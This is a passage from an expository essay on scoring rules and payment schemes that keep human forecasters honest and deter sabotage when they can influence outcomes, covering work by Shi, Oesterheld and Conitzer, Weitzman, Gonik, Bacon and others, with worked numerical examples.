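| 2 | 0.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 |

A forecaster who believes (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) expects a utility of 1.1 for the principal. If she reports 1.1, her expected score is 5.21. If she makes late delivery certain and reports 1, her expected score is 5.00. The more accurate forecast no longer makes up for the score she loses by harming the principal.

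In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer find the same mathematical form in a setting where an expert recommends an action and the principal carries it out. They interpret the payments as shares in the principal's project. In the table above, the forecaster receives a flat fee of 4 and buys 2m shares for a total of m². Each share pays the principal's utility. The price of the next share rises as she buys, and she stops when it equals what she expects a share to pay, so her purchase reveals her estimate. Because g must never decrease, she can never hold a negative number of shares and so cannot bet against the project. This is close to McCarthy's idea of selling the business to the weatherman, except that the forecaster chooses how much of it to buy.

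Expected utility may be all the principal needs to decide whether to continue a project, but it is less helpful for planning. A 50% chance of cancellation calls for a backup supplier and a guaranteed delay calls for a new schedule, but the expected utility is 1 in both cases. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that their rules cannot strictly reward honesty about the variance or the probability of a particular outcome.

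The principal can still ask for the whole distribution, but an invented distribution with the right average gives the forecaster the same expected score as an honest one and takes less work. If he needs reliable probabilities for each outcome, he can pay forecasters using an ordinary strictly proper scoring rule, provided they have no influence over the project.

Bacon and colleagues note that Shi and colleagues' theorem also extends to continuous outcomes, such as a completion time, with the forecaster reporting the mean instead of a full distribution.

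### Uncertain preferences and limited actions

Shi and colleagues extend their model to principals whose utility is uncertain and to forecasters who can take only some actions. In both cases they find a wider range of aligned rules. The range is wider because there are fewer actions to guard against.

Suppose that one department values the three outcomes at 0, 1 and 2, while another values late delivery more highly, at 1.5. Requiring that the forecaster never gain from an action that harms either department would be too strict, because the payments would have to lie on a straight line when plotted against each department's utilities, and only a fixed fee does that.

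A weaker demand is that she never gain from an action that is bad for both. The payments can then combine the two sets of utilities:

S(r, i) = a(r) + c_1(r)u_i + c_2(r)v_i,

where u and v are the two sets and neither c_1(r) nor c_2(r) is negative. The expected-score function becomes G(p) = g(u·p, v·p), with g convex and never decreasing in either expected utility. The forecaster now has a reason to report both numbers honestly. In this example they determine the whole distribution: the difference between them is half the probability of late delivery, and the other two probabilities follow. An aligned rule can therefore be strictly proper for all three outcomes. With many outcomes, two sets of utilities would reveal only part of the distribution, and each further set can reveal more.

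At the extreme, the principal may know only how he ranks the outcomes. An action is then certain to harm him only if it shifts probability from better outcomes to worse ones. To deter all such actions, the rule must pay at least as much for a better outcome as for a worse one, whatever the report. Under the three-outcome quadratic rule, a better outcome can pay up to 2 less than the next-worse one. Adding bonuses of 0 for cancellation, 2 for late delivery and 4 for on-time delivery therefore makes the rule aligned and keeps it strictly proper.

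The principal gives up some protection in return. Under this rule, a forecaster facing an even chance of cancellation and on-time delivery expects 2.50. She can raise this to 3.00 by making late delivery certain. That action helps a principal who values late delivery at 1.5 and harms one who values it at 0.5. A designer who knows only how the principal ranks the outcomes cannot tell which of these principals he is working for, so he has no basis for discouraging the action.

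Limits on the forecaster's actions work in a similar way. If the forecaster can delay a delivery but cannot get the project cancelled or speed it up, the only harmful action left is to make an on-time delivery late. A bonus of 2 for on-time delivery deters this under the quadratic rule, and the principal can still ask for all three probabilities. Bacon and colleagues assume a similar limit. Their worker can take longer than necessary, or pretend that a finished task is unfinished, but she cannot finish faster than her best effort allows.

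A limit on the forecaster's actions can widen the set of aligned scoring rules only if it restricts the direction in which she can move the probabilities. If she can move them by at most five percentage points in any direction, she gains less from sabotage, but the set of aligned rules stays the same. Once she has reported, her expected payment changes in proportion to the change in probabilities, so if a large change raises her payment, a small change in the same direction does too. A limit on size matters only when it brings her gain below the cost of acting.

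A designer who relies on a limit also has to be right about it. If the forecaster turns out to have a friend on the committee that cancels projects, a bonus for on-time delivery alone doesn't stop her from reporting a high chance of cancellation and then asking her friend to cancel the project.

### Objections

An aligned rule pays forecasters for luck as well as for forecasting well. Under the repaired quadratic rule, a forecaster assigned to a project with a 0.9 chance of success expects a payment of 1.81, while an equally well-informed colleague whose project has a 0.1 chance expects 1.01. The ordinary quadratic rule pays both of them 0.91 on average. Under the repaired rule, staff would compete for promising projects, and the principal could learn little about who forecasts well from ranking them by total payment.

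The principal can correct for this if he has a reasonable estimate of each project's chances before anyone reports. Subtracting 0.9 from every payment on one project and 0.1 from every payment on the other brings both forecasters back to an average of 0.91. The subtraction does not affect the pay gap, so the rule stays aligned. But a forecaster can then lose money, unless the principal also pays her a fixed fee large enough to cover the loss.

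The correction works less well for people who already know more than the principal. Suppose he puts a project's chance of success at 0.5 and subtracts 0.5. Someone who knows it will succeed can expect 1.50, while someone who knows it will fail can expect 0.50. If taking part is voluntary and takes some effort, the people with bad news have the least reason to come forward, and they may be the ones he most needs to hear from. Once they take part, they have as much reason as anyone to be honest. Reporting 0 instead of 0.5 earns them an extra 0.25, which is also what someone with good news gains by reporting 1 instead of 0.5. The principal should therefore enrol forecasters before they learn anything about the project.

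The bonus also makes payments riskier. Under the ordinary quadratic rule, a forecaster who believes the probability of success is 0.5 and reports it receives 0.75 whether the project succeeds or fails. With the bonus, she receives 1.75 if it succeeds and 0.75 if it fails. If she dislikes risk, she can narrow this gap by reporting a lower probability. In the extreme case where her utility is the logarithm of the payment and she has no other money, her best report is about 0.36. The distortion shrinks when the payment is small compared with her wealth, but she always reports a lower probability than she believes.

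Another objection is that the principal has to state his preferences. In a large organisation this may start an argument that a neutral-looking payment rule would have avoided, and competitors may infer from the size of the bonuses which projects matter. With three or more outcomes, he must also choose between ranking them, which gives weaker protection, and assigning them numerical utilities, which he may find hard to do.

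If the principal states the wrong utilities, the rule rewards actions that raise his expected utility as stated, not as it really is. Suppose he states utilities of 0 for cancellation, 1 for late delivery and 2 for on-time delivery, but late delivery is actually worth 1.8 to him. A forecaster who is certain of late delivery expects a score of 5.00 under the rule in the table. If she switches to a plan that delivers on time with probability 0.6 and otherwise ends in cancellation, her expected score rises to 5.44, but the principal's true expected utility falls from 1.8 to 1.2.

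If no stated utility is off by more than ε, an action that raises the stated expected utility can lower the true expected utility by at most 2ε. Rough utilities are therefore good enough to prevent disasters, provided that the list of outcomes separates disasters from successes.

That condition is easy to miss. A company might count any launch by the deadline as a success, even if nobody tested the product. If skipping the tests raises the chance of an on-time launch from 0.3 to 1, the forecaster gains an extra 0.21 by skipping them under the ordinary quadratic rule and an extra 0.91 under the repaired rule. The bonus that stops her from sabotaging the launch therefore makes skipping the tests more than four times as profitable, so the company should define success as an on-time launch of a product that has passed its tests.

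## Paying people to forecast their own work

In many jobs, the person who makes a forecast also produces the result. Factory managers promise a level of output and then run the factory, salespeople predict their own sales, and programmers estimate when they will finish. The principal can't stop these people from influencing the outcome, because he employs them to do that. He needs a payment rule that makes them forecast honestly and work as well as they can.

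### The Soviet bonus scheme

The Soviet Union introduced a rule of this kind for its enterprises in 1971. Until then, planners set each enterprise a target and rewarded its manager for meeting it, so managers understated what their factories could produce. *The new Soviet incentive model* (Weitzman, 1976) analyses the new scheme, in which managers chose their own targets and a higher target brought a larger planned bonus.

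The planners first propose a target t₀ and a bonus B₀. The manager replaces t₀ with her own target t and produces an output y. Her bonus is

B₀ + β(t − t₀) + α(y − t) if she meets the target, and

B₀ + β(t − t₀) − γ(t − y) if she falls short.

She earns β for each unit she adds to the target and α for each unit she produces beyond the new target, and she loses γ for each unit she falls short of it. The scheme requires 0 < α < β < γ, so she earns more for a unit if she promised it in advance, but loses more for failing to produce a promised unit than she earned by promising it. Suppose α = 1, β = 2 and γ = 4, and the planners propose a target of 80 and a bonus of 100.

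| Manager's target | Bonus if she makes 90 | Bonus if she makes 100 | Bonus if she makes 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 120 | 130 | 140 |
| 100 | 100 | 140 | 150 |
| 110 | 80 | 120 | 160 |

If a worker knows how much she will produce, she earns the most by announcing that amount. Whatever target she has announced, she earns more by producing more.

Usually she is unsure. Consider what happens if she raises her target by one unit. If she would have exceeded the target anyway, she gains β − α, because a unit that would have earned α now earns β. If she falls short, she loses γ − β. She should keep raising the target until the expected gain equals the expected loss:

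(β − α) × P(y ≥ t) = (γ − β) × P(y < t).

The two probabilities add up to 1, so

P(y < t) = (β − α) / (γ − α).

The manager therefore announces a *quantile*, the level that her output has a given chance of falling below. For rates of 1, 2 and 4, that chance is one third. If she expects to make between 90 and 120 units, with every amount equally likely, she announces 100 and expects a bonus of 140. Announcing the average, 105, would reduce her expected bonus to 138.75.

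The planners can choose which quantile the manager reports by setting α, β and γ. If α is as far below β as γ is above it, she reports the median. Raising α or γ makes her report more cautious, and raising β makes it more ambitious. Soviet standards called for α to be at least 30% below β, and γ at least 30% above it.

So far, the manager's output has depended only on luck. Suppose now that she can make up missing units through extra effort, which is as bad for her as losing 3 per unit. She will do so, because each missing unit would cost her 4. The 3 then replaces the 4 in the formula, and the chance becomes (2 − 1)/(3 − 1), or one half. She announces 105, the median of what she would make without extra effort, and works harder whenever output would otherwise fall below it, so she always meets her target.

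Weitzman recommends basing the rates on what output is worth to the economy. He would set β to the value of an extra unit that other factories knew about in advance, α to the value of an unexpected one, and γ to the cost of a unit that fails to arrive. The manager's bonus then rises and falls with the benefit to the principal, much as his income would if he bought the business from her. Weitzman found no evidence that Soviet planners had seriously worked out these values.

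Poorly chosen rates can reward the wrong actions. After announcing 100 units, the manager would rather make exactly 100 than take an equal chance of making 80 or 122. The gamble would produce 101 units on average, but her expected bonus would be 111, compared with 140 for making exactly 100. Her caution helps a principal whose other factories stop when parts run out, but not one who cares only about total output.

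Some economists would remove targets from pay altogether. Jensen (2003) argues that pay that rises in a straight line with results gives employees no reason to lie or game the system, though he concedes there is little evidence on how much target-based systems cost firms. Such pay also gives employees no reason to forecast carefully. Weitzman thinks coordination makes targets worth the trouble, since a factory needs to know in advance how many parts it will receive, and parts that arrive unexpectedly may be almost worthless.

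The scheme does not solve the *ratchet* problem, in which planners respond to a good year by demanding more in the next. If the manager makes and announces 110 units instead of 100, she earns an extra 20. But if this leads the planners to raise t₀ by 10, she loses 20 in every later year. The Soviet reform was supposed to keep the rates and the proposed targets fixed for five years at a time, which would have weakened the problem. In university lecture slides, Grigoriadis nevertheless blames the ratchet for the scheme's failure in practice.

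### Forecasts from sales staff

Incentives can bias sales forecasts in either direction. If a company turns a salesperson's forecast into her quota, she has reason to make it as low as possible. But Scheele's *Using the right incentives to improve forecast accuracy* reports that companies often receive forecasts that are systematically too high, and that incentive systems can be one reason. For example, a salesperson on commission may forecast too high so that the company keeps the warehouse full.

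In 1978, J. Gonik described in the *Harvard Business Review* a scheme he had designed for IBM's sales operations in Brazil. He wanted to pay people for what they sold, reward effort even in difficult areas, and get fresh information about the market. The scheme measures both sales and forecasts as fractions of a quota for each territory, so a salesperson in a poor area can still do well. *Salesforce Incentives, Market Information, and Production/Inventory Planning* (Chen, 2005) gives the formula, which has the same three rates as the Soviet scheme. According to Gonik, the scheme worked.

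Chen tested the idea in a model in which sales depend on the salesperson's effort, the state of the market and luck. The salesperson knows whether the market is strong or weak, but the firm does not. Chen compared Gonik's scheme with a *menu of linear contracts*, from which the salesperson picks a combination of salary and commission. The firm can infer the state of the market from her choice, because a high commission is worth more to her when the market is strong.

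In 81 numerical examples, the best single combination of salary and commission earned the firm 3.97% less on average than Gonik's scheme, which earned 4.27% less than the best menu. Chen thinks the menu may do better because it can lead to more effort in a strong market than in a weak one, while Gonik's scheme produces the same effort in both.

The menu gains this advantage by leaving salespeople in the weak market with no financial reason to try, which Gonik wanted to avoid. In all 81 examples, the two states are equally likely and so far apart that, by Chen's formula, the best menu pays a flat salary in the weak market. Chen points out that Gonik's scheme is also easier to extend. A new territory needs only a new quota, while a menu needs a salary and a commission rate for each state the new market might be in.

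### Forecasting when a task will be finished

A programmer who estimates how long a task will take can easily make it take longer. Bacon and colleagues study this problem in a model with a worker and a manager, who each have private information about the task. The worker tells the manager what she knows, or claims to know, and the manager forecasts a completion time y. The worker then chooses how hard to work, which nobody else can see, and finishes at time x. The company scores both of them on x and y.

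A plain quadratic score such as 100 − (x − y)², where x is the forecast and y is the actual number of days, rewards delay. If a worker forecasts 6 days and finishes in 4, she scores 96, but if she pretends to be busy until day 6, she scores 100. She can also plan the delay in advance. If a task is equally likely to need 4 or 8 days, an honest forecast of 6 scores 96 either way, but she can guarantee 100 by forecasting 8 days and always taking 8.

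Bacon and colleagues ask for a scoring system with four properties:

- *Information sharing:* the worker tells the manager everything she knows.
- *Report the mean:* the manager forecasts the average time the task would take at the worker's best effort, given what both of them know.
- *Best effort:* the worker never gains by slowing down, whatever the forecast.
- *Collusion-proofness:* the two cannot increase their combined score by agreeing to misreport or to delay the work.

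Rewarding the worker for speed and the manager for accuracy is not enough. Suppose the manager forecasts that a task will take y days and it takes x days. The worker scores 2y − x and the manager scores 100 − (x − y)². If both know that the task needs 4 days and behave honestly, the worker scores 4 and the manager 100. If they agree on a forecast of 8 days and the worker takes 8 days, the worker scores 8 and the manager still scores 100. Even without an agreement, the worker would withhold any information that might lower the forecast.

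The theorem in the paper states which scores have all four properties. The worker's score and the manager's score must each have the form

S(x, y) = f(x) + G(y) + (x − y)G′(y),

where G is convex, and neither the worker's score nor the sum of the two scores may ever rise as x rises. The terms with G are the convex formula for proper rules, applied to an average instead of a probability. The term f(x) works like the bonus in the previous section and lets the company reward speed.

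One such rule, for times and forecasts between 0 and 10 days, is

S = −20x + 2xy − y².

Here G(y) = y² and f(x) = −20x. If the worker expects to take m days on average, her expected score is

(10 − m)² − 100 − (y − m)².

The forecast appears only in the last term, so she scores best by forecasting honestly, with y = m. After she has made the forecast, each extra day changes her score by −(20 − 2y), which is a loss for any forecast below 10. A forecast of exactly 10 makes her score −100 however long she takes, and she can beat that by forecasting honestly. If she plans a delay and forecasts it accurately, m rises and (10 − m)² falls, which lowers her score.

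Adding 200 makes every score non-negative. For the task that needs 4 or 8 days, an honest forecast of 6 then earns 116 on average, a forecast of 4 or 8 earns 112, and always taking 8 days with a forecast of 8 earns 104. If the company scores the worker and manager by the same rule, the worker also wants to share what she knows. Suppose only she knows how long the task will take, and the manager would otherwise forecast 6. By telling the manager, she raises her score from 132 to 136 if the task needs 4 days, and from 100 to 104 if it needs 8. They cannot gain by colluding, because their combined score is twice the score of each.

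The longer the forecast, the smaller the reward for speed. The worker loses 12 for each extra day after a forecast of 4, but only 4 after a forecast of 8. Bacon and colleagues assume she has no preference for slow work. If working slowly is worth 5 a day to her, she will slow down after any forecast above 7.5. Replacing −20x with −25x prevents this, because each day of delay then costs her at least 5.

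A system at IBM prompted this research. From 2009, the company used "Blue Sheets" to record managers' predictions and actual completion times for its internal IT projects. It used these records to score both workers and managers, and gave recognition to the top scorers. The scoring had none of the four properties. Bacon and colleagues saw some evidence of collusion in the data, but it was difficult to draw firm conclusions because employees had reported much of the data themselves.

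### How splitting a task changes the score

A worker can often divide a task into parts and ask to forecast each one separately. The company benefits if she learns something about the second part from the first, but she may split the task just to collect more scores. Bacon and colleagues prove that under rules of the form f(x) + 2cxy − cy², such as the one above, a worker with two unrelated subtasks always prefers to split them if all scores are non-negative. The company then pays twice without getting a more accurate forecast.

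Allowing negative scores can reverse this preference. Under the rule −20x + 2xy − y², two unrelated parts that take 2 days each on average earn −72 in total if she forecasts them separately and −64 if she forecasts them together. But negative scores create another problem when a worker has a queue of tasks. She may prefer one ten-hour task that scores −2 to a one-hour task that scores −1, because the short task leaves nine hours for more tasks with negative scores. The company can correct for this by adding a large bonus for completing the whole task, if it can tell a whole task from a part.

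The company can then control how much she splits by adding a constant C to the score for each forecast. In the example, splitting changes her expected score by C − 8 if the parts are unrelated. If they are related, she also gains from what she learns from the first part. Suppose that each part takes 1 or 3 days with equal chance, and that the second takes the same time as the first with probability r and an independent time otherwise. Learning adds r² to her expected score, so she splits if C + r² is at least 8. With C = 7.75, she splits when r is at least 0.5.

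Bacon and colleagues simulated a task with three subtasks, each of which took 0.5 or 1 unit of time. The whole task was either easy or hard, and a parameter p controlled how reliably the time each subtask took reflected that difficulty. They compared six ways of grouping the subtasks and ran at least 10,000 trials for each setting. When p was low, the worker did best by forecasting the first subtask alone and the other two together. From about p = 0.7, she did best by waiting to see how long the first subtask took, then forecasting the other two separately only if it had been slow. Raising C led her to forecast each subtask separately instead of making a single forecast for the whole task, but it also raised the average score the company had to pay.

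Letting the worker update a forecast during a task is harder. If the company averages the scores of all her forecasts, she can submit many of them just before she finishes. If it asks for forecasts at fixed intervals, she may slow down to fit in another one. If it weights each forecast by how long she kept it, she may spend longer on the parts she can predict well. Bacon and colleagues left this problem open.

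### Contracts as scoring rules

In *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules*, Papireddygari and Waggoner (2022) study an agent who must decide whether to acquire information, unlike the worker in the model above, who already has it. The principal offers a menu of contracts, each specifying a payment for every possible outcome. The agent may do costly research, then picks a contract, and then chooses an action. The principal sees her choice of contract and the outcome, but not her research or her action. He may never charge her money, a condition called *limited liability*.

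For example, a television producer must choose between two scripts. She can first pay for a study, which has a 70% chance of finding that subscribers prefer shows with a female lead. If it does, the first script has an 80% chance of becoming a hit and the second has a 50% chance. If it does not, the chances are 40% and 30%. The first script costs more to produce. The company wants her to do the study, make the first script if subscribers prefer female leads, and make the second if they do not.

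The producer's information and her choice of script determine the probability p of a hit, and she picks the contract with the highest expected payment at p. Plotted against p, each contract's expected payment is a straight line that touches a convex curve G. The menu is therefore a proper scoring rule, and picking a contract is equivalent to reporting p for an expected payment of G(p). The company has to find a curve for which the plan it wants gives her the largest expected payment after costs.

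Papireddygari and Waggoner's mechanism pays for good work with the same gain, G(p′) − G(p), that can reward planned sabotage. The agent can improve her forecast by changing the outcome's probability, and the principal designs the rule so that she does this by taking the action he wants.

Suppose the first script costs the producer 20 more than the second, and the study costs 5. The company could use 100 times the repaired quadratic rule from the previous section, which gives G(p) = 100(1 + p²). Or it could offer only two contracts, one that pays 90 for a hit and nothing for a flop, and another that pays a flat 35. These are the producer's expected earnings after costs.

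| Producer's plan | Quadratic rule | Two contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Does the study and chooses the script accordingly | 128.5 | 41.9 |
| Makes the first script without the study | 126.2 | 41.2 |
| Makes the second script without the study | 119.4 | 39.6 |

She prefers the company's plan in both cases, and she would also lose by doing the study and then ignoring it. But the quadratic rule costs the company 147.5 on average, compared with 60.9 for the two contracts. Papireddygari and Waggoner prove that a curve with a few straight pieces is always enough, and they give an efficient method for finding the cheapest one.

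The cheapest rule for buying information can be dangerous when the forecaster can affect the outcome. Papireddygari and Waggoner show that if she cannot, the principal can minimise his expected payment by offering a menu of bets, each of which pays only if one particular outcome occurs. For example, the study that costs 0.16 moves her probability of success from 0.5 to 0.1 or 0.9. The principal offers her a choice between 0.40 if the project succeeds and 0.40 if it fails. She expects 0.36 with the study and 0.20 without it, so the gain just covers the study's cost. The quadratic rule would cost him 0.91. But a forecaster who can sabotage the project can skip the study, bet on failure and collect 0.40 for certain.

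Their general method can account for sabotage if the principal knows it is possible. He has to list every action the agent could take, what it would cost her, and how it would change the outcome's probabilities. Shi and colleagues' rules need only the principal's utilities, and they guard against actions he has not thought of. In the television example, neither contract pays more for a flop, so the producer has no reason to cause one. But if she takes the flat 35, she also has no reason to promote the show.

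### Risk aversion and the laboratory evidence

Risk aversion can distort forecasts even when the principal pays no bonus for success. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) illustrates this with a quadratic rule that pays up to 100. An analyst who believes that a project has a 0.75 chance of success can report this and receive 93.75 if it succeeds or 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25. If she dislikes risk enough, she will instead report 0.5, which pays 75 either way.

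Weitzman shows that a risk-averse manager chooses a lower target under the Soviet scheme. In the earlier example, a manager with logarithmic utility and no other income would announce about 98.6 instead of 100. The distortion would be larger if her guaranteed bonus were smaller.

Accounting researchers have tested pay schemes of this type in the laboratory by measuring *slack*, the amount by which people set their targets below what they expect to achieve. In an experiment published in 1988, William Waller found that a truth-inducing scheme reduced slack among risk-neutral participants but not among risk-averse ones. In another experiment published that year, Chow, Cooper and Waller gave some participants private information about their own performance. Those participants built in less slack under truth-inducing pay than under a scheme that rewarded them for beating an easy target.

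A low forecast can still be useful if the principal knows how much the forecaster has lowered it. In Chen's model, a risk-averse salesperson under Gonik's scheme shifts her forecast by the same amount in strong and weak markets. A firm that knows how risk-averse she is can calculate this amount and infer the true state of the market from her forecast.

The principal can also change the payments. As Liu and Saona explain, if he knows her utility function, he can set each payment so that its utility to her equals her score under an ordinary proper scoring rule. If he does not know it, he can use the score as her chance of winning a fixed prize, so that a score of 0.79 gives her a 79% chance. Whether or not she likes risk, she then wants the highest possible chance of winning, which she can get only by maximising her expected score.

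## What alignment costs when many people forecast

A bonus for the good outcome keeps a single forecaster from profiting from harmful actions at a modest cost, but the cost can rise steeply when many people forecast. With n forecasters, any principal-aligned mechanism must in the worst case pay on the order of n times as much as a mechanism that is not aligned, which Shi and colleagues call the "overpayment" result. A market scoring rule pays many forecasters cheaply because most of the payments cancel, but the bonus cancels too.

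### Why the bonus cancels in a market

Suppose a market on a project's success uses the quadratic rule and the current forecast is 0.8. A trader moves it to 0.3. If the project succeeds, she receives 0.51 − 0.96 = −0.45. If it fails, she receives 0.91 − 0.36 = 0.55. She is therefore better off by 1.00 if the project fails.

Adding a bonus of 1 for success to the market's scoring rule, as the principal would for a single forecaster, does not change the trader's payment. She receives the new forecast's score minus the old one's, and both scores now include the bonus, so she still receives 1.51 − 1.96 = −0.45 if the outcome is success. Any payment that depends only on the outcome cancels in the same way.

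He therefore has to pay the bonus to her personally. A bonus of 1.00 for success would give her 0.55 whatever the outcome. But he cannot set the bonus after seeing her report to equalize her payoffs. If he promised to do that for any trader who lowered the forecast from 0.8 to r, she would receive 0.64 − r² whatever happened, and she would report 0 to maximize that amount, regardless of her belief.

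The bonus for success must be fixed before the trader reports, and it must be large enough for any report she might make. If she moves the forecast from q to r, success pays her 2(r − q) more than failure. This difference is lowest at r = 0, where success pays her 2q less than failure, so the bonus must be at least 2q. That is 1.60 if the market is at 0.8 when she arrives, and 2 if it is at 1.

The total paid in personal bonuses grows with the number of traders. If ten traders in turn look at a forecast of 0.9 and leave it there, the ordinary market pays them nothing. With the bonuses, they receive 1.80 each if the project succeeds, or 18 in total. The ordinary market never pays out more than 1 in total, however many people trade, and never more than 0.25 if it opens at 0.5.

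Dividing the credit differently does not preserve a common bonus. *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* (Conitzer, 2012) studies mechanisms that compute a probability from the evidence people report. One adds people's evidence in a fixed order and pays each person for the improvement in the score. Another averages these payments over all possible orders. A third pays each person the score with everyone's evidence minus the score without hers. All three are based on differences between two scores, so a bonus included in both cancels. The bonus remains if the principal pays each person a whole score, either for her own forecast or for the group's, but then he pays n scores.

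Conitzer objects that a principal who scores people individually pays repeatedly for the same information. In his example, two people have the same evidence and a third has different evidence. The event's probability is 0.7 given either piece of evidence and 0.9 given both. If the event happens, an ordinary quadratic market that opened at 0.5 pays the three people 0.16, 0 and 0.08. Suppose the principal instead pays each person by the *aligned quadratic rule*, which gives 2r − r² for success and −r² for failure. (This is the repaired rule from earlier with a flat 1 subtracted, so G(r) = r².) Each person then receives 0.91 for reporting 0.7, for a total of 2.73 instead of 0.24.

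### The theorem

A fixed fee is aligned and can be as small as the principal likes, so a fair comparison of costs has to hold the incentive for accuracy constant. Shi and colleagues corrected their definition of this incentive in an erratum. A *dummy report* is one that a forecaster gives whatever she believes. A proper scoring rule provides *incentive c* if, for every dummy report r, there is some distribution p under which honest reporting earns at least c more in expectation:

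S(p; p) − S(r; p) ≥ c.

A mechanism in which everyone reports once guarantees incentive c if this holds for every forecaster and every combination of reports by the others.

Under the quadratic rule, the safest dummy report is 0.5. It costs a forecaster (p − 0.5)², which is at most 0.25, so the rule provides incentive 0.25. The incentive a rule provides also limits how much a forecaster will spend on research. If a rule does not provide incentive c, some dummy report always earns within c of the best possible payment, so research that costs c or more is never worth doing. Even if a rule does provide incentive c, research that costs less than c may not be worth doing, because a study may tell her much less than certainty would.

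The lower bound on cost assumes that forecasters can refuse to take part, so an honest forecaster must never expect to lose money, whatever she believes. She might believe that the worst outcome is certain, so the dummy report that it is certain must pay at least zero in that outcome. Because the rule is aligned, the same report pays at least as much in every other outcome, so it never loses money.

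Incentive c requires that, for some belief, honest reporting earns at least c more than this dummy report, and therefore at least c. Under an aligned rule, an honest forecaster expects the highest payment when she is certain of the best outcome, so she must receive at least c if she reports that certainty and is right. This is true of every forecaster, whatever the others report. If all n report certainty in the best outcome and it occurs, the principal pays at least nc.

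If everyone trades once in a fixed order, an ordinary quadratic market that opens at 0.5 and has its payments multiplied by 4c guarantees each trader an incentive of c. This market never pays out more than c in total, so the aligned mechanism costs at least n times as much.

The principal can reduce the cost to exactly nc by offering every forecaster the same optional bet, in which she wins c if the project succeeds and loses c if it fails. The offer is aligned and provides incentive c, but her choice reveals only whether she thinks success is more likely than failure. To learn her exact probability, he can add a small multiple of the aligned quadratic rule, which costs slightly more.

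### When the gap is smaller than n

The ordinary market is cheap because traders who make the forecast worse pay part of what the others earn. But many companies cannot take money from employees who forecast badly. If no forecaster can lose money, even an unaligned mechanism has to pay out in proportion to the number of forecasters, n. With two outcomes, each forecaster must be able to earn at least c by correctly predicting one of them with certainty. Averaged over every combination of certain reports and both outcomes, the total payment is therefore at least nc/4.

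A company in this position could offer each forecaster a separate bet that pays c either if the project succeeds or if it fails, whichever the forecaster chooses. This costs at most nc. The aligned version lets each forecaster choose between a flat c and 2c if the project succeeds, which costs at most 2nc, only twice the maximum for the separate bets.

The theorem also overstates the gap when the principal wants many people to do expensive research. The ordinary market offers each trader incentive c given what the others have reported, but the traders together can never earn more than c. Ten people who each have to spend $160 on a study will not all do it unless the principal pays them at least $1,600 in total, and a market that pays out at most $250 cannot cover that. The full factor of n matters most when people already have the information or can get it at little cost.

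Goals other than alignment can also multiply a market's cost by n. In *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, Ghoneim and Williamson (2012) want traders to report honestly and without delay. In their example, a trader in a logarithmic market on a software release date expects to earn 0.020 if he trades first, but 0.192 if he waits until another trader has moved the forecast further from his belief. To remove the reason to wait, they pay each trader as if he had traded just after whichever forecast in the market gives him the largest expected payment. One trader's charge then no longer matches another's reward, so the bound on the market maker's loss becomes n times the largest possible difference between two scores. For a quadratic market that opens at 0.5, the bound rises from 0.25 in total to 1 per trader.

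### Possible savings

The principal could collect forecasts from all n forecasters and pay one of them, drawn at random. If he uses the aligned quadratic rule multiplied by $1,000, the most he can pay falls from $1,000n to $1,000. Honest reporting is still optimal and sabotage is still unprofitable, but each forecaster has only a 1/n chance of being paid, so her incentive falls from $250 to $250/n. With ten forecasters, a study that was worth $160 to each of them is worth $16. To restore the old incentive, he must multiply the payments by n. This returns the expected cost to its original level, and he may have to pay one person as much as $1,000n.

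When the prize goes to the forecaster with the highest score instead of a random one, forecasters can often raise their chance of winning by reporting more extreme beliefs than they hold. Witkowski, Freeman, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2021) point this out in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* and propose competitions that select a winner without this incentive to exaggerate. But no competition for a fixed prize can both be aligned and reward accuracy. With two outcomes, alignment requires that no forecaster be more likely to win after failure than after success. The forecasters' chances of winning add up to 1 in both cases, so nobody can be more likely to win after success either. Each forecaster's chance must then be the same after either outcome, so being accurate cannot raise it.

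Dividing every payment by n, like the random draw, caps the total but weakens the reward for research. The saving is worthwhile only if the principal doesn't need to encourage research. A strictly proper rule makes honesty optimal however small the payments are, so small payments may be enough for people who already know the answer and need only a reason to respond.

Admitting fewer forecasters saves money without weakening anyone's incentive, but the principal loses whatever the excluded people knew. In Conitzer's example, two people have the same evidence, so the principal could leave one out without losing any information. But he has to choose whom to admit before seeing the reports, so he needs some idea of who knows the same things.

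The principal may save much more if it knows of limits on what forecasters can do. A limit does not help if everyone can still do some harm, because Shi and colleagues prove a similar overpayment result for forecasters with restricted actions. But a forecaster who cannot affect the project at all needs no bonus. If only three people out of a hundred can affect it, the principal can pay those three by the aligned quadratic rule and run an ordinary market for the other 97. This costs at most $3,000 for the three and $250 for the market, or $3,250 in total, compared with $100,000 for paying all hundred by the aligned rule. The plan does not work if one of the three tells a friend in the market to bet on failure and then makes the project fail.

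The bonus may also be unnecessary when each trader has little influence on the outcome. Chakraborty and Das, in *Trading On A Rigged Game*, expect the incentive to manipulate to be weak in that case. In a quadratic market with payoffs multiplied by $1,000, a trader who trades once can be at most $2,000 better off after failure than after success. If she can lower the chance of success by only one percentage point after she trades, she gains at most $20 from doing so, and the bonus is unnecessary if the action would cost her more than that.

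This calculation holds only if there is a limit on how much each person can trade. A trader who lowers the forecast from 0.8 to 0.3 three times, with others raising it back in between, has a $3,000 stake in failure. Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock (2016), in *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets*, study a similar conflict of interest among people who vote on how a market should settle and may hold bets in it. They derive conditions under which payments can still make honest voting worthwhile.

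An entry fee lowers the average cost if forecasters sign up before they learn anything. Suppose each starts at a probability of 0.5 and can run the study that moves them to 0.1 or 0.9. Under the aligned quadratic rule, a forecaster who plans to run the study expects $410 before seeing the result. A fee of $250 cuts this to $160, which is the amount the study adds to the expected payment. The largest possible payment per person falls only from $1,000 to $750, so the largest possible total still grows with the number of forecasters.

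### Budgets for 10 and 100 forecasters

These figures are for a $250 bet and for the quadratic rules multiplied by $1,000. The row with three insiders is for a project that nobody else can affect.

| Mechanism | Incentive for each forecaster | Most it can cost with 10 | Most it can cost with 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary market opening at 0.5, not aligned | $250 | $250 | $250 |
| Optional bet on success | $250 | $2,500 | $25,000 |
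| Aligned quadratic rule | $250 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Aligned quadratic rule, with $1,000 added so nobody can lose | $250 | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Aligned quadratic rule, one forecaster drawn at random | $25 with 10, $2.50 with 100 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
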